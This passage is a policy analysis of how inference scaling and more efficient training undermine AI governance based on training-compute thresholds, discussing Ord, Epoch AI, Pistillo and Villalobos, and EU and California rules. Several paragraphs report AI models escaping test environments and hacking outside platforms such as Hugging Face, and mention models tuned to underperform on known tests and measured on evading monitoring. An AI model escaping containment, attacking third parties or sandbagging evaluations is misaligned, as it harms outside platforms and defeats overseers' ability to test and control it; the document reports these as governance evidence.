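A capability score at one token budget is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do, and the gap varies by model. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early as the budget grew, while later ones generally kept improving, so a small-budget test would underrate the newest models most. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing scores over a wide range of budgets, with the upper end showing what a well-funded actor could achieve. They did not sort their models by training compute, so their experiment doesn't show how much inference compute can replace a given amount of training compute.

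### Does the cost of inference persist?

A developer pays for training once but pays for longer thinking with every answer. Ord expects this to burden AI companies for as long as they depend on inference. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* uses a chart from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete by how long those tasks take a person. The task length each agent could manage levelled off as spending rose. Ord divided the cost of a task by the hours a person would need and found that xAI's Grok 4 cost $0.40 per hour of human work at its cheapest point but $13 where its plateau began. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 per hour at its limit, compared with about $120 for a human engineer. METR had estimated the OpenAI prices from those of o1, and Ord suspects that they are several times too high.

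Part of the rise in spending comes from agents taking on larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a two-hour job takes more work than a ten-minute one for people too, so an agent's costs can rise without making it less competitive. Redwood Research suspects that most of the progress in 2025 was of this kind, but it illustrates the argument with invented data.

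Epoch AI replied to Ord that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which compares the prices of running benchmarks over time, finds the same five- to tenfold range. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on tests than in general use. Scarcity could also slow the trend. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in May 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

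Epoch AI's reply is persuasive for a customer who can wait a year or two. If costs fall five- to tenfold a year, a fourteenfold cost increase disappears in 14 to 20 months. But much of that fall comes from newer models that reach the same score with fewer or cheaper tokens, which doesn't help someone running an existing model. Better inference software and better chips do help. Chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, chips alone would take nearly seven years to offset a fourteenfold increase in inference.

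## Do the thresholds miss capable systems, and can they be repaired?

Some of the most capable models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, below the thresholds in California and New York. Their developer, Anthropic, attributes this to better training methods. Heavy use of inference compute could also make systems trained below a threshold highly capable, but the evidence that it does is mostly calculation.

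### Ord's argument

In March 2025, Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggested a rule of thumb for comparing a model that uses a lot of inference with one that relies on training alone:

effective OOM = OOM of pre-training + 0.7 × OOM of extra inference

Ord considers a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute. Those 4 orders of magnitude of inference are equivalent to 2.8 orders of magnitude of training, so the model performs like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds up to 10^27. By the same rule, the model would need about 27 times the usual inference compute to match one trained at the European threshold, and about 720 times to match one trained at the Californian threshold.

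The 0.7 comes from earlier work, including work by Jones and by Villalobos and Atkinson. Ord takes this work to show that 1 OOM of inference often helps as much as 0.5 to 1 OOM of pre-training. With that range, the model in the example could end up between 10^26 and 10^28. The middle of the 0.5 to 1 range fits the rate of about 1.4 to 1 that MIRI later estimated from reasoning models.

It is less clear that the rate holds over four orders of magnitude. Pistillo and Villalobos expect a plateau for most tasks that would stop Ord's model at about 10^26 FLOP. Their estimates reach 10^27 FLOP only for tasks such as mathematics and coding. Extra inference has also helped very little on problems that a smaller model almost never solves.

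Ord acknowledges the plateaus and says a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual inference compute might waste most of it, but adds that companies are quickly finding ways to use more. OpenAI's o3, for example, used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. But o3 and o1-mini are different models, so the comparison doesn't show how much a single model gains from 10,000 times as much inference compute.

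Ord's conclusion softened during 2025. In the March abstract, Ord warned that rapid growth in inference would "derail" governance through training-compute thresholds. By October, Ord wrote in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that it would "potentially undermine" such measures. Ord left the example with 10,000 times the inference unchanged but added a reason to keep the thresholds. Models with a lot of training compute can use extra inference too, so the most capable systems will probably still be above the thresholds.

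This is a good defence if the aim is to find the leading models, as it largely is in the EU, where the law compares a model with the most advanced ones. It is weaker if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability. Ord points out that someone who needs only a few very good answers, for instance about how to obtain chemical or biological weapons, would have more models to choose from.

### Inference that goes into training

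A company can also use large amounts of inference compute internally to produce training data. A reasoning model writes many proofs or programs, a checker discards the ones that fail, and the company trains its next model on the rest. Ord cites suggestions that OpenAI trained o3 partly on the outputs of many runs of o1.

Repeating this process could bring much larger gains. The precedent is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. In each round, the current network played 25,000 games with the help of a tree search that called the network thousands of times. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, and the improved network guided the next round of searches. After 40 days and 29 million games, the program had an estimated rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. The final network still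 rated 3,055 without any search, so training had moved much of the search's benefit into the weights.

Ord calls this iterated distillation and amplification, and is unsure whether it would work for language models. The process might level off quickly, or work only in fields such as mathematics where a computer can check the answers. As of October 2025, Ord had seen no laboratory use it successfully on a language model.

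The European rules count much of this inference towards the training total, because they include compute used to generate training data. Ord expects this to take a model over the threshold. However, he reads the Act as requiring oversight only once a company places the model on the EU market. A company could keep its best model for internal use, and nobody outside would know how capable it was.

The count can also restart when a developer trains a new model. Suppose each round of training takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP, including the compute used to generate the data. Three rounds on the same weights add up to 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold. If the third round instead trains a new, smaller model to imitate the model from the second round, the new model's total is 4 × 10^24, because the Commission's guidelines don't count the compute used to train a parent model.

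Pistillo and Villalobos describe a deliberate version of this, where a developer trains an "incognito" model above the threshold, never sells it, and uses it to teach a smaller model below the threshold. They estimate that reusing a model in this way can cut training compute by up to a factor of ten. They would regulate the smaller model whenever its teacher is above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold for models built this way. The smaller model needs no extra inference when customers use it, so this is a loophole in how regulators count training compute.

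California's rules may catch less. Their definition of training compute doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer could argue that inference used to generate data doesn't count at all.

### Frontier models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took much less. They included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). AI companies usually keep these figures secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them had a competitive downside.

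The figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply that the word "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's largest models used more than 10^26 FLOP.

McCandlish credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research. Heim and Koessler had expected better algorithms to weaken a fixed threshold slowly enough for regulators to adjust. By the time of McCandlish's disclosure, only 14 months after Governor Newsom signed California's law, most of a leading developer's new models were already below the law's threshold.

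Training totals don't measure how much inference also contributes to these models' capabilities. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pre-training loss measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training result than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Reinforcement learning and longer thinking both contribute to gains like these, and a single index score doesn't separate their effects. The index scores also come from tests run with different settings.

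In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the incident, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. After the hack, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

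McCandlish blames this on relying only on the 10^26 threshold, but also says that Anthropic can't see other developers' training figures. The explanation must therefore depend on someone else's account of OpenAI's models, which makes the incident weaker evidence than Anthropic's disclosure about its own models.

California published the results of a review of its AI safety laws on 18 November. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The review recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI systems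 that design their own successors. If the standards applied to every company, it would matter much less whether a model had crossed 10^26 FLOP. Testing during development would also cover models that a company never sells.

### Counting inference towards the threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting inference compute into training compute. A model would cross the threshold if its training compute plus the training equivalent of its extra inference exceeded the limit. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10^15 FLOP for inference instead of a compute-optimal 10^11. They treat this increase as equal to about 2 orders of magnitude of training, so the model counts as having used 10^26 FLOP, well over the European threshold. They describe the increase in inference as 3 orders of magnitude, although it is 4, but this error doesn't affect the result if performance levels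 off after 3.

A larger problem is the choice of baseline. Pistillo and Villalobos define inference compute per request, but the baseline of 10^11 FLOP is roughly what such a model uses for a single token. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 10^14 FLOP, 3 OOM above the baseline. Read literally, the rule would put the model over the European threshold every time it wrote a few paragraphs. A workable version would first have to define a normal answer.

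The result also depends on the exchange rate that the law assumes. Across the range of rates in *GATE*, three orders of magnitude more inference compute would make this model count as about 3 × 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP, which could put it on either side of California's threshold. The true rate varies by task.

Ord raises the more basic objection that the present thresholds are meant to pick out "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". If they also counted inference compute, the same weights could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. The developer of a model anyone can download would have no way of knowing whether it was above the threshold.

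Pistillo and Villalobos argue that developers may rarely use heavy inference to avoid regulation, because it makes every answer more expensive. They also argue that enforcement would be difficult for mathematics and coding, where inference can replace the most training. A regulator would have to monitor how people use models trained with as little as 10^22 or 10^23 FLOP, and hundreds of models had already been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP by the end of 2024.

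### Lowering the threshold

Ord suggests keeping the rule tied to the model, with a threshold that stays at 10^26 FLOP of pre-training for most models but drops to something like 10^24 for those whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. Developers know whether they have given a model such training, so nobody would need to monitor customers.

Ord cautions that this makes the rules more complicated and blurs a clear line. Reasoning training is also now common, so the exception could cover most new models. Resampling, however, works without special training. The number of companies affected might still be manageable. Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 40 organisations with models above 10^24 FLOP in December 2024, and fewer than 20 above 10^25.

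Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a simpler approach, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large AI developers. According to IT之家, McCandlish thinks this could affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. McCandlish considers that reasonable.

The usual objection to a lower threshold is that it would burden smaller firms, since a well-funded start-up can afford to rent the chips for 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic's restriction to large developers addresses this objection, but it would exempt a small company with a very capable model. A lower threshold would also give regulators more models to handle. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

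Lowering the threshold helps catch systems that fall below it through better training or heavy inference, though only for a while in the case of better training. A tenfold reduction offsets about seven months of algorithmic progress at MIRI's estimated pace. The benefit lasts longer against heavy inference. At MIRI's rate of 1.4 to 1, an operator who stayed below the new threshold would need about 25 times as much inference per answer as before to match the same capability.

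### Moving away from training compute

Regulators could test what systems can do instead of relying on how developers trained them. Ord proposes capability thresholds based on tests with large inference budgets. According to Ord, SB 53 doesn't permit this, but the EU could do it under its power to designate models by their capabilities. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers of the most advanced models to take inference compute into account.

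Anthropic also favours tests over a single input measure. Radar Digital reports that the company would combine evaluations of finished models with measures of how well the models can evade monitoring and how much AI development they do. Independent evaluators would have access to the laboratories' internal processes. Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed shared limits based partly on pre-training loss. Kaplan worries that a limit on pre-training alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, with its own safety risks.

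Capability tests would address both efficient training and heavy inference, which no FLOP threshold does. Their main weakness is that somebody has to decide which models to test, and thresholds are meant to make that decision with little effort, before training begins. Developers can also tune a model to do badly on a known test. The tests need a very large token budget, since even 50 million tokens was too few to find any model's limit in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises.

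Another approach is to regulate companies. Ord sees some merit in this because it could cover powerful models that a company uses only internally. A company's duties would depend on its overall AI work, so it could not avoid them by keeping each model just below a threshold.

The difficulty is deciding what to measure. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose sorting a company's compute by purpose and restricting the part used to make AI more capable. They aim to slow the leading companies, but a regulator could also use the same accounts to decide which companies to watch. Companies would have an incentive to relabel their work, so Westover and Sheffield would rather count too much as capabilities work than too little. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but it would give companies no reason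 to move compute to safety research. Rules for AI companies also don't cover an outsider who downloads a model and runs it with a very large budget.

The remaining option is to impose duties on inference itself, which none of the regimes that Ansari compared had done. A law could, for example, require cloud companies to identify customers who run models on a large scale. Ord expects such checks to be less effective for inference than for training, because inference doesn't need one large data centre and many more suppliers can provide it.

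The amounts of compute support Ord's doubt. If an ordinary answer takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP, one that uses 10,000 times as much takes 2 × 10^18, which an A100 chip running at its rated speed can perform in less than two hours. A cloud company would have little chance of noticing a customer who did this once. It could notice a customer who did it for 100,000 problems, since the total would be 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or more than 20 years of work for one chip.
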